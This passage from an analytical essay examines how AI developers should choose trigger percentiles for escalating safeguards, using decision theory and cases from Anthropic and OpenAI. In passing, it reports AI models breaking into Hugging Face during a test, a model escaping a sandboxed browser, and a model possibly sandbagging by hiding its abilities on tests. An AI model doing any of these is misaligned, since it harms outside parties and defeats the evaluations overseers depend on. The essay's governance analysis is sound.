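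A developer can use the central estimate and still allow for error by lowering its trigger by a fixed margin. In the invented example, lowering the trigger from 16 hours to 5.1, a margin of 1.645 doublings, matches the 95th-percentile rule only while the standard deviation stays at one doubling. The table shows what happens when the standard deviation changes and the trigger stays at 5.1 hours.

| Standard deviation | Chance of late escalation with the fixed margin | Median projection at which the 95th-percentile rule triggers | Head start of the 95th-percentile rule over the central estimate |
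|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | 0.05% | 9.0 hours | 3.3 months |
| 1 doubling | 5% | 5.1 hours | 6.6 months |
| 1.5 doublings | 14% | 2.9 hours | 9.9 months |
| 2 doublings | 21% | 1.6 hours | 13.2 months |

The fixed margin always gives a head start of 6.6 months. To keep the risk at 5%, the developer needs half that when the standard deviation is half a doubling and twice that when it is two doublings.

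Finkel called the chosen percentile the "level" of conservatism and the distance from the central estimate the "amount". Under a percentile rule, the level stays constant and the amount shrinks as knowledge improves, whereas with a fixed margin it is the level that changes. Finkel thought that applying a standard safety factor to central estimates would lead to haphazard decisions, some much too cautious and others not cautious enough. A developer that used one margin for hacking, biology and self-improvement would have the same problem, because its projections for the three are unlikely to be equally uncertain.

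Unlike a percentile rule, a fixed margin does not depend on each new estimate of the band's width. Suppose the true standard deviation is one doubling but the analyst reports half a doubling, whether by mistake or because the company would prefer not to escalate. Under the 95th-percentile rule, the company will then wait until the median projection reaches 9 hours, and the chance of a late escalation will be 21% instead of 5%. A fixed margin of 1.645 doublings would have kept it at 5%. A percentile rule is better when the company can measure its uncertainty reasonably well. When it cannot, a fixed margin is safer, provided the margin allows for a wide enough band.

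### Waiting for a demonstrated crossing

Some people who distrust projections would go further and wait until a test shows that the model has crossed the capability threshold. This avoids false alarms, except those caused by errors in the test, and gives the company firm evidence to justify an expensive response.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement shows how late the response could then start. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the Critical level in two ways. The leading indicator is a research agent that outperforms human scientists. The lagging indicator, which appears only after the capability has taken effect, is AI producing new generations of models at five times the earlier pace for several months.

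*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, objects that this is too late. If "several months" means six, the developer will have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace before the threshold is reached. If the safeguards take another six months to build and development continues at the same speed, the total rises to five years' worth. OpenAI could reply that the lagging indicator is only a backstop, since the leading indicator is enough by itself. But an agent that outperforms human scientists also shows that the threshold has already been crossed, and it could start speeding up research as soon as it exists.

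The post also complains that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how many months count as several, and that no outside body evaluates self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would assess the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This adds scrutiny, but it is different from deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

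The definition may change, as Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred to the 2025 version when it designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI acted before that designation. Two weeks earlier, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold as one reason for the urgency of its work on stronger safeguards. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the attack appeared to show that the models had already reached the Critical level. A demonstrated crossing can therefore be a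 matter of judgement too, and the company that has to pay for the response may be the last to accept it.

A more measurable threshold would help. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reports that the company has published its perplexity results over time, as a step towards the shared metric it has suggested. The forum post suggests that companies should halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. Two months is about 334 working hours, more than four doublings above the 16 hours at which METR's current tasks stop giving reliable results. Until someone builds longer tasks, nobody could show that a model had crossed that threshold, and a company that wanted to act in time would have to rely on a projection.

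## The case for letting the costs choose the percentile

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a third position, in which the right trigger percentile depends on how much worse a late escalation is than a false alarm. Neither the median nor the 95th percentile is therefore correct in itself. A company should estimate how much worse first, and can then find the percentile with a short calculation. Meteorologists worked out this method decades ago because farmers, airlines and road crews use the same forecasts but lose very different amounts when the forecasts are wrong.

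### The cost-loss rule

The method is called the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it back to 1922, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits Thompson's work of 1952 and Murphy's of 1977. Suppose a road crew can grit a road at a cost *C*. If it does not grit and ice forms, accidents and delays cost *L*. When the chance of ice is *p*, leaving the road alone costs *pL* on average, so the crew should grit when *pL* is greater than *C*:

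*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Richardson cites a ratio of 0.125 for winter gritting, so the crew should go out whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%. The crew will often grit a road that would have stayed clear, but over many winters this is still the cheapest policy.

Gritting does not prevent every accident. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, therefore count only the part of the loss that action can prevent. If a response averts a share *e* of the loss, the rule becomes:

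*p* > *C* ÷ (*eL*)

Safeguards against a dangerous AI capability would avert only part of the loss, because people may get around them and because a model may cross the threshold before they are ready. Suppose a crossing without safeguards would cause a loss of 100 units, and safeguards that cost 8 units would avert 40 units of that loss. The company should order them when the chance of a crossing is above 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. If they would avert only 20 units, it should wait until the chance is above 8 ÷ 20, or 40%.

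### From costs to a percentile

Another way to write the rule uses regret, which is how much worse off the company is than if it had known what would happen. A false alarm wastes the cost of the response, *C*. A late escalation costs *eL* − *C*, because a timely response would have saved *eL* and cost *C*. Escalating is the better choice when:

*p* × cost of a late escalation > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

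The trigger percentile is the value of 1 − *p* at which the two sides are equal:

trigger percentile = cost of a late escalation ÷ (cost of a late escalation + cost of a false alarm)

For the safeguards above, a false alarm costs 8 units and a late escalation costs 32. The cost ratio is therefore 4 to 1, and the trigger is the 80th percentile, since 32 ÷ (32 + 8) = 0.8. The table gives the percentile for other cost ratios.

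| Cost ratio | Trigger percentile | Chance of crossing that justifies escalating | Loss averted per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 50% | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 80th | 20% | 5 |
| 9 to 1 | 90th | 10% | 10 |
| 19 to 1 | 95th | 5% | 20 |
| 39 to 1 | 97.5th | 2.5% | 40 |

The 31% chance of a crossing in the invented example justifies any response whose cost ratio is above 69 ÷ 31, or about 2.2.

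A road crew has to decide tonight, but a company that does not order safeguards today can order them next month. The formula still works if the company counts its costs by the month. Delaying the order by a month adds a month without protection if the threshold comes before the safeguards, and saves a month of having them too early if the safeguards come first. The company should stop delaying when the expected cost of the added month without protection is larger than the expected saving. The cost ratio is then the cost of a month without safeguards divided by the cost of having them a month too early.

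### What each percentile assumes about costs

Statisticians reach the same result when they ask which single number makes the best forecast, because the answer depends on the cost of errors. According to *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), the mean is best when the cost grows with the square of the error, and the median is best when the cost is proportional to the error and equal in both directions. When the cost is proportional but higher for errors in one direction, the best forecast is a percentile other than the median.

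*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) applies this to someone deciding how much protection to buy. Each unit too many wastes *C*, each unit too few loses *L* − *C*, and the best amount is the 1 − *C*/*L* quantile of the forecast. An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides how capable a model its safeguards should handle. If each unit too few is four times as costly as each unit too many, the developer in the example would design its safeguards for a 20-hour model, the 80th percentile of its six-month projection.

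Picking a percentile also implies a cost ratio, as Ben Bouallègue and colleagues point out. A company that escalates on the central estimate treats a late escalation as no worse than a false alarm. The 95% level used in fisheries and nuclear safety corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1, and the 97.5th percentile that METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max corresponds to 39 to 1.

*C*/*L* varies widely among people who use weather forecasts. Richardson's examples include 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers, 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. These ratios correspond to trigger percentiles from the 88th to the 99th.

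A single trigger suits few of these users. Richardson tested five-day forecasts of rain for the winter of 2001–02. A yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but users below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. All of them did better with probability forecasts, as long as each acted when the probability reached their own ratio.

An AI company should probably use different percentiles for different capabilities, because a late response to a biological weapons capability could do far more harm than a late response to a moderate hacking capability. Using one percentile throughout, as Finkel advises, does make risks easier to compare.

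### A ladder of responses

Escalation covers responses with very different costs, so one capability may need several trigger percentiles. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) describes how to choose among several grades of protection. The user lists the expense of every combination of response and outcome, weights each expense by the probability of the outcome, and picks the response with the lowest total. A low-cost response should usually have a higher trigger percentile than a costly one.

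The table applies this to three steps, each added to the ones above it. The costs are invented, and an unprotected crossing again costs 100 units.

| Step | Added cost | Added share of the loss averted | Chance that justifies it | Trigger percentile | Expected total cost at a 31% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0 | 0% | – | – | 31 |
| More testing | 1 | 20% | 5% | 95th | 26 |
| Building safeguards | 8 | 40% | 20% | 80th | 21 |
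| Holding a release | 15 | 30% | 50% | 50th | 27 |

Because the chance is 31%, the developer in the example has reached the first two steps but not the third. On the trend line, more testing was due 4.6 months ago, work on the safeguards was due 1.4 months ago, and holding a release will be due in two months.

The company has to value each step by the additional loss it averts. If the safeguards averted 60% of the loss instead of 40%, a hold might avert only another 10%. The hold would then cost 15 units to save 10, so it would not be worthwhile even if a crossing were certain. The share of the loss that testing averts is probably the hardest to estimate, because testing averts harm only when the results change what the company does next.

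The steps also have different lead times. Safeguards take six months in the example, but a company can hold a release on the day it is due. It could therefore wait until then to decide, when it has better information about the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. A company that reaches the third step six months ahead has reason to plan for a hold, for instance by warning customers that the release may be delayed.

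A precaution with benefits and no costs does not belong on the ladder, because a company should take it whatever the projection shows. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) note in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a paper on early warnings of climate tipping points, that such an action needs no warning system.

### Disputed costs

The cost ratio is very hard to know, which is the obvious weakness of this position. Zhu and colleagues found little if any information on most users' ratios even for weather forecasts, and they warn that some losses, such as loss of life, do not translate into dollars.

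Richardson describes a method that does not require prices. The user compares a certain outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and says at what odds the two seem equally good. A board could ask itself how high the chance of a crossing would have to be before it preferred ordering safeguards to waiting, and the answer would give the trigger percentile directly. The method also allows for risk aversion, since a user who could not absorb a very large loss will want to act at a lower probability than the average costs suggest. But the method reveals only the board's own preferences, and most of the people a late escalation could harm are not on the board.

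A company can choose its cost estimates to get the answer it wants. To avoid ordering safeguards at a 31% chance, the developer in the example only has to claim that a late escalation is no more than twice as bad as a false alarm. That claim might even be honest if the company counts only its own losses. Suppose a false alarm costs the company $10 million, while a late escalation costs it $20 million and everyone else $380 million. The company escalates at a 33% chance if it counts only its own losses, which give a cost ratio of 2, but at 2.4% if it counts everyone's, which give a ratio of 40. Writing about climate warnings, Du Plessis and colleagues similarly point out that costs and benefits often differ between populations, so the result tends to depend on the motives of whoever decides.

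Some AI companies allow themselves to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework as accepting that the expected benefits may outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. The framework gives the sensible example of releasing a model with hacking abilities to trusted parties if it would help defenders more than attackers. But a company that weighs the benefits only after seeing the test score can justify almost any decision.

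Choosing the ratios in advance is a partial remedy. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, uses the same rule to decide whether a kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. It reports results for seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9, all fixed in advance. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) also assesses its forecasts over a range of ratios rather than at a single one. An AI company could publish the range it considers reasonable and what it would do at each end.

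The company often would not need an exact cost ratio. In the example, a board member who puts the ratio at 5 and another who puts it at 50 can agree to order the safeguards, because both figures are above 2.2. At high ratios, the exact figure also makes little difference to the timing. Raising the ratio from 19 to 39 brings escalation forward by only 1.3 months.

Very high ratios cause a different problem, because the escalation date can depend almost entirely on the shape of curve the analyst assumed. Someone who thinks a late escalation could contribute to a catastrophe might put the ratio at 1,000 to 1. The trigger percentile would then be the 99.9th, and the company would escalate more than 12 months earlier than under the central-estimate rule. A series of 14 models, like METR's, is far too short to locate that percentile.

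### Harm that grows with the overshoot

The cost-loss rule treats all crossings as equally harmful. That fits most AI companies' thresholds, which, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes, use capability as a proxy for risk. But a model with a 60-hour horizon is probably more dangerous than one with a 17-hour horizon, even though both have crossed a 16-hour threshold.

The chance of a crossing can therefore be a poor guide to the expected harm. Suppose two projections both give a 31% chance of crossing, one with a standard deviation of half a doubling and the other with a standard deviation of two doublings. If the model does cross, it overshoots by an average of 0.3 doublings in the first projection and 1.3 in the second, which correspond to horizons of about 20 and 39 hours.

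Rising harm also changes which percentile is best. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a paper on staffing call centres, explains that percentiles are the best forecasts when costs are proportional to the error. When costs grow with the square of the error in both directions, the best forecast is an expectile, which accounts for how far off each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

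For an AI company, each month of having safeguards early may cost about the same, while the cost of each additional month of lateness may rise in proportion to how late the company already is. Suppose the 80th percentile is right for these costs when the projection's standard deviation is one doubling. With the same costs, the right percentile is about the 70th at half a doubling and the 88th at two doublings. A company that wrote the 80th percentile into its policy would therefore be too cautious when the standard deviation was less than one doubling and not cautious enough when it was more.

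*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm. Analysts would describe representative scenarios for each danger, separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it, and link the added harm to indicators such as benchmark scores. The estimate would rise with capability and depend on how the company released the model. Expected harm is the right quantity for a cost-based rule, though Koessler and colleagues' doubts about the reliability of such estimates still apply.

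A simpler fix is to add a second, higher threshold with its own cost ratio, much as OpenAI has both a High and a Critical level. If the developer in the example set this threshold at 64 hours, the chance of reaching it within six months would be 0.6%. That would justify a response only at a cost ratio above about 160.

### When no single probability is defensible

These calculations all assume that the company has a single probability. Du Plessis and colleagues say there is generally no accepted way to quantify the chance that a forecasting method's own assumptions will fail, so every forecast is conditional on them. AI projections have the same problem. The 31% in the example assumes a doubling every 4 months. With METR's long-run doubling time of 7 months, the chance of a crossing falls to 13%. With a doubling every 3 months, close to METR's figure for models since 2024, it rises to 50%.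 An analyst who does not know which trend will continue has a range of probabilities from 13% to 50%.

Sometimes the range does not affect the decision. A response is justified at every probability in the range if its cost ratio is above about 7, and at none of them if the ratio is below 1. For ratios in between, the company needs another rule.

Under the best-known cautious rule, maxmin expected utility, the company evaluates each option at the probability that gives it the worst expected outcome, then picks the option whose worst case is best. Escalating and waiting both do worst when a crossing is most likely, so the company acts as if the chance were 50% and takes any response with a cost ratio above 1. This applies the upper-bound approach to the probability itself.

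Carter measured the cost of a rule of this kind in weather forecasting. The rule places confidence limits around each probability and picks the response with the lowest worst-case expense. For five-hour forecasts of cloud height in Seattle, it cost 11.2% of the losses that protection could have prevented, compared with 10.3% for the ordinary rule and 7.8% for perfect forecasts. A cruder tactic, preparing for weather one category worse than forecast, cost 13.2%. The cautious rule added only about a tenth to the ordinary rule's expense, but an AI company should expect a larger increase because its range of probabilities would be much wider.

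The maxmin rule has two well-known faults. One is that only the edge of the range counts. A company with a range from 13% to 50% would act exactly like one with a range from 49% to 50%, and a single analyst who argued for 90% could change the decision.

Acting on the highest estimate can also lead a company to escalate whatever the result of a test. Suppose the chance of a crossing is 20% and the trigger is 25%, so the company waits. It then runs a test, and its analysts disagree about how to read the score. Some think the chance of a high score is 80% if a crossing is coming and 40% if not. Others think those figures should be reversed, because a low score may mean the model is hiding its ability. After a high score, the chance of a crossing is 33% on the first view and 11% on the second. After a low score, it is 8% on the first and 43% on the second. The highest estimate is above 25% in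 both cases, so the company orders safeguards after either result, even though it did not think they were justified before the test.

Minimax regret is less extreme. The company works out each option's expected regret at every probability in the range, then picks the option whose highest expected regret is smallest. Waiting has its highest expected regret at the top of the range and escalating has its highest at the bottom, so the company escalates when the midpoint is above the probability at which its costs justify escalating. In the example the midpoint is about 31%, which happens to match the original estimate.

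*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) compares the two rules for a planner choosing between medical treatments. Under minimax regret, a planner who can give different people different treatments would split them between the two. A company could do something similar if partial safeguards gave proportionate protection. With a trigger of 20% and a range from 13% to 50%, minimax regret would have it build about 80% of the full safeguards. But the result still depends on the edges of the range, and adding a third option that the company would never choose can reverse the company's choice between the other two.

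Even a percentile that the company has derived correctly from its costs may be a poor choice if the forecasting model is wrong. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) studies decisions that depend on whether an estimated probability passes a threshold. One American guideline, for example, recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. Dominitz and Manski show that the best threshold for a correct model may not be the best for a flawed one. In some of their simulations, a flawed model did almost as well as a correct one once they chose a suitable threshold for it, but only when they could assume that the risk never fell as the patient characteristic in the model increased. An AI company would similarly have to choose its percentile to suit the errors in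 its own projections, and it has very few past projections to learn those errors from.

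## What late and early escalation cost

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put safeguards in place before they were sure a model needed them, and have described what this cost. These decisions give an idea of how large the cost ratio is. Most of them concerned models the companies had already built, so they are evidence about the cost of precaution but don't test whether anyone can project a capability six months ahead.

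### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic explained that its policy required ASL-3 for any model that reached a capability threshold or that it could not show to be far enough below it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

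Preparation began with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes that model as far enough below the threshold to need only ordinary protections. But the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to be near or past the threshold soon. This was a rough projection, with no date or percentile. The company decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests had shown a need by then, so that the safeguards would be ready in time and it could start finding their faults.

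The tests of Opus 4 then produced unclear results. Anthropic's system card for the model describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the average scores were 25% without the model and 63% with it, an improvement of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 times or more would add significant risk.

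The central estimate was therefore within the acceptable range, but each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the margins describe the spread among participants, the 95th percentile for the improvement is roughly 3.4 times. If they are standard errors of the averages, it is about 6.3 times. Both figures are above 2.8, so on this trial alone, ordinary protections would have been acceptable under the central estimate but not under the upper bound. Anthropic reasoned less formally, judging the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

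Other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score below 50% would have ruled the danger out and one above 80% would have indicated it. But every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes, and Anthropic considers a written plan a weak substitute for real work with materials and equipment.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check both users' requests and Claude's answers, and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people to look for ways around the classifiers. The company introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy of it. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, and another requires a second person to approve each request for access.

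Anthropic describes the extra computing the classifiers need only as "moderate". About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, at the low end of the 5–10% it had expected ASL-3 to require, and it would presumably have employed many of them anyway. The classifiers block some legitimate questions, though Anthropic expected this to affect little of its traffic and allowed exemptions for organisations it had vetted. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) concluded that the company had managed all this "at reasonable costs".

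These descriptions come from Anthropic, mostly without figures, and the company has an interest in showing that the burden of safety is manageable. Its conduct partly supports them. Anthropic had said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, commits it to maintaining or improving them.

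Later evidence did not settle whether Opus 4 had needed ASL-3. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which randomly assigned beginners to work with or without AI models. The beginners attempted five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Anthropic called the results ambiguous, and it now describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". It also said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

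This makes it impossible to say whether the decision was a false alarm. If it was, the waste was probably limited to the months before the safeguards were needed, because Anthropic's later models are more capable and the company can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low.

### OpenAI's preparations for High capability

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) stated that the company expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards on models such as o3, which it judged to be below that threshold and which therefore did not strictly require them. It used what it learned from this practice to improve its detection systems and the work of its human reviewers.

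The following month OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, according to the company's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

The second announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), reported scores on capture-the-flag hacking exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began to plan and test as though each new model could reach High. It released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

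The December decision is the clearest case of a company escalating on a projection, and it is closer to an upper-bound rule than the June decision was. In June OpenAI wrote that its models would reach High, as a company might when reporting a central estimate, while in December it wrote only that each model could. But neither announcement gave a probability, and in both areas OpenAI treated a model as High within about two months. Both rules might well have triggered escalation by then, so these cases do not show which works better.

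OpenAI's announcements gave little public warning. A company that needed six months to build its safeguards and started on the day of either announcement would have been late. OpenAI had been working on its own safeguards before the announcements.

OpenAI did not describe the downsides of its December decision. It warned that no system could guarantee to prevent all misuse in cybersecurity without severely affecting defensive work, because attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge. It proposed a programme to give vetted defenders more access than other users. An early escalation would therefore hinder defenders whom OpenAI had not yet vetted.

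### Astra

Astra is the case in which precaution had the largest downside. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before. It designated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September.

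Between those dates OpenAI gathered stronger evidence. In case Astra had seen a public test's answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. So the August alarm was not false, at least by OpenAI's own assessment.

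The table shows what OpenAI held back. Some of the pauses followed the July breach of Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, so the Astra decision does not account for the whole total.

| Work held back | How long |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped straight after the breach; OpenAI restored a limited route fairly quickly and reviewed the rest case by case |
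| Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules | From 7 August; a significant amount was still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Advanced cybersecurity features for most users | Only a small group of testers had access at first |

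Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring also needed ongoing computing. OpenAI estimated that it used about 20 units of computing to check what the monitored models did for every 100 units it used to run them.

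Escalation also burdened users. OpenAI warned that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems as AI-assisted attacks increase.

Early escalation doesn't account for all of this. If Astra was already as capable in early August as OpenAI later concluded, it reached the threshold before the required controls were in place, so the company escalated late. OpenAI's earlier monitoring, for example, had covered the work it thought riskiest but not every run in which a model used tools. The company would have needed the isolation and monitoring in any case, but starting earlier would have avoided some of the stoppages.

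A company that stops work when it finds it has escalated late therefore bears part of the harm itself, because stopping delays its most valuable projects.

### How lead times affect the choice

The choice between the central estimate and the upper bound hardly matters for safeguards that take very little or very long to build. In the invented example, if the standard deviation is one doubling at every lead time, the two rules differ today only for safeguards that take between 1.4 and 8 months to build.

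If the safeguards can be ready before the projection's upper bound reaches the threshold, the developer can wait even under the upper-bound rule. If they won't be ready until after the median has passed the threshold, the developer must start now under both rules. A projection over a few weeks would probably have a narrower band, which would somewhat raise the shortest preparation time at which the rules differ.

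Strengthening a classifier after someone has found a way around it is one of the quicker measures, and Anthropic aims to do it within days or weeks. Isolating a company's research computers takes longer. OpenAI still had much of this work to do 11 days after its announcement about Astra, and it restarted its largest run only after three weeks.

SL5, the highest security level for model weights defined by the research organisation RAND, is meant to protect against the most capable governments. In a report that Anthropic cites, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic planned to fund ambitious research on how to reach very high security.

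If such protection took two years in the example, the median projection would be 256 hours when it was ready. Even with a standard deviation of two doublings, there would be about a 98% chance that capabilities passed the threshold before then. A developer that expects to need such security gains little from choosing a trigger percentile, because under any sensible rule it would start at once.

### Harm that cannot be undone

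A company can usually reverse an escalation that proves to be a false alarm, although it does not get back the time and money. OpenAI restarted the training it had paused, and Anthropic kept the option of removing its safeguards. But some harms from a late escalation are permanent. Anthropic's current policy addresses, among other risks, new biological weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more.

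Stolen weights are another example. Anthropic's classifiers work only while the company runs the model on computers it controls. A thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere, without the classifiers or the monitoring, and keep doing so after Anthropic improved its security. If someone steals the weights during a one-month delay in security, misuse could continue indefinitely, whereas a one-month delay in safeguards on a model that stays on the company's computers gives people only that month to misuse it.

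The same is true when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Anthropic's standard notes that a model with published weights might be unable to pass its tests of misuse resistance, because further training can probably remove the safeguards easily. The developer needs a projection even if it decides whether to publish on the day of release, because people keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on the security benchmark that Barnett and Thiergart describe. A published model could therefore cross a threshold months after its release, when nobody can recall it. The developer should project what others will be able to do with the model over its useful life and compare the upper bound of that projection with the threshold.

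Keeping a model private does not remove the danger either, since incidents in 2026 showed that models can harm outsiders while their developers are still testing them.

Irreversible harm raises the cost ratio, but by how much depends on the unknown probability that crossing the capability threshold without safeguards leads to catastrophe. Suppose a false alarm costs $100 million, safeguards ready in time would prevent any catastrophe, and 1 in 100 unprotected crossings would lead to one. Acting at the 95th percentile would then be worthwhile if a catastrophe cost at least $200 billion. At $200 billion, the expected loss from an unprotected crossing would be $2 billion. After subtracting the $100 million cost of escalating on time, late escalation would be $1.9 billion worse than timely escalation, or 19 times the cost of a false alarm.

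A very severe pandemic could easily cost that much. If only 1 in 10,000 unprotected crossings led to a catastrophe, the catastrophe would have to cost $20 trillion, which only a worldwide disaster would. The cases give a rough idea of what a false alarm costs, but none shows what a late escalation would cost if the harm were catastrophic, so they aren't enough to calculate the ratio.

### Delayed benefits and less careful competitors

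The case for escalating on the upper bound is weaker when the response withholds something valuable from people outside the company. Holding back a model that finds security flaws delays defenders' repairs, and restricting a biology model can hinder legitimate research on vaccines and diagnostics.

Selective access reduces the harm from false alarms, so a company that has vetted its users in advance can reasonably act at a higher percentile. Anthropic exempts vetted users from some of its classifiers, and OpenAI planned to expand defenders' access to Astra's advanced features after the first tests. But vetting takes time and probably favours large organisations that a company already knows, so small teams of defenders may have to wait longest.

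Rivals present a harder problem. Anthropic once committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its current policy, Anthropic says that the risk to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

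It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

The longer a company stops, the more ground it loses. If horizons double every 4 months, a rival's horizon would grow by about 8% while the company stopped entirely for two weeks, and to 2.8 times its starting value over six months. OpenAI's pauses were much closer to two weeks, and it did not stop all its work.

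Anthropic's argument is about stopping, and it gives little reason not to prepare early. The company built its ASL-3 safeguards without pausing and has kept them regardless of what its rivals do. It reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Starting early can make a long hold less likely, because more of the work is done by the time the model reaches the threshold. Concern about rivals is therefore a reason to use a high percentile of the projection when deciding whether to build safeguards, and a lower one when deciding whether to hold back a model.

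Rivals also affect how much harm the safeguards prevent. OpenAI warned in its biology announcement that other organisations might not take the same precautions. If a rival releases an equally capable model three months later with no safeguards, most people who want to misuse one can switch to it. The careful company's safeguards then prevent about three months' worth of harm, so the cost ratio is lower than it would be without rivals. Security against theft also loses value once anyone can download a comparable model.

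### Costs to the company and costs to others

Most victims of a late escalation would be outside the company, so a company that weighs only its own losses will often set the trigger percentile too low. But false alarms also hurt outsiders, by blocking customers' requests and delaying better tools for defenders, so the company can also set the percentile too high.

The next table adds other people's costs to the earlier invented figures. A false alarm still costs the company $10 million and a late escalation $20 million, but a false alarm now also costs customers and defenders $30 million. The last three rows assume that a late escalation costs other people $380 million, $60 million or $20 million. The percentiles come from the earlier formula.

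| Costs counted | False alarm | Late escalation | Cost ratio | Trigger percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's only | $10 million | $20 million | 2 | 67th |
| Everyone's, severe harm | $40 million | $400 million | 10 | 91st |
| Everyone's, moderate harm | $40 million | $80 million | 2 | 67th |
| Everyone's, slight harm | $40 million | $40 million | 1 | 50th |

The ratio for everyone combined lies between the company's ratio and the ratio for other people. When the possible harm is severe, as with biological weapons, counting the effects on other people raises the percentile to escalate on. Counting them lowers the percentile when a late escalation would do little damage and a false alarm would inconvenience many users. A company that blocks harmless questions to protect its reputation may be escalating too readily from its users' point of view.

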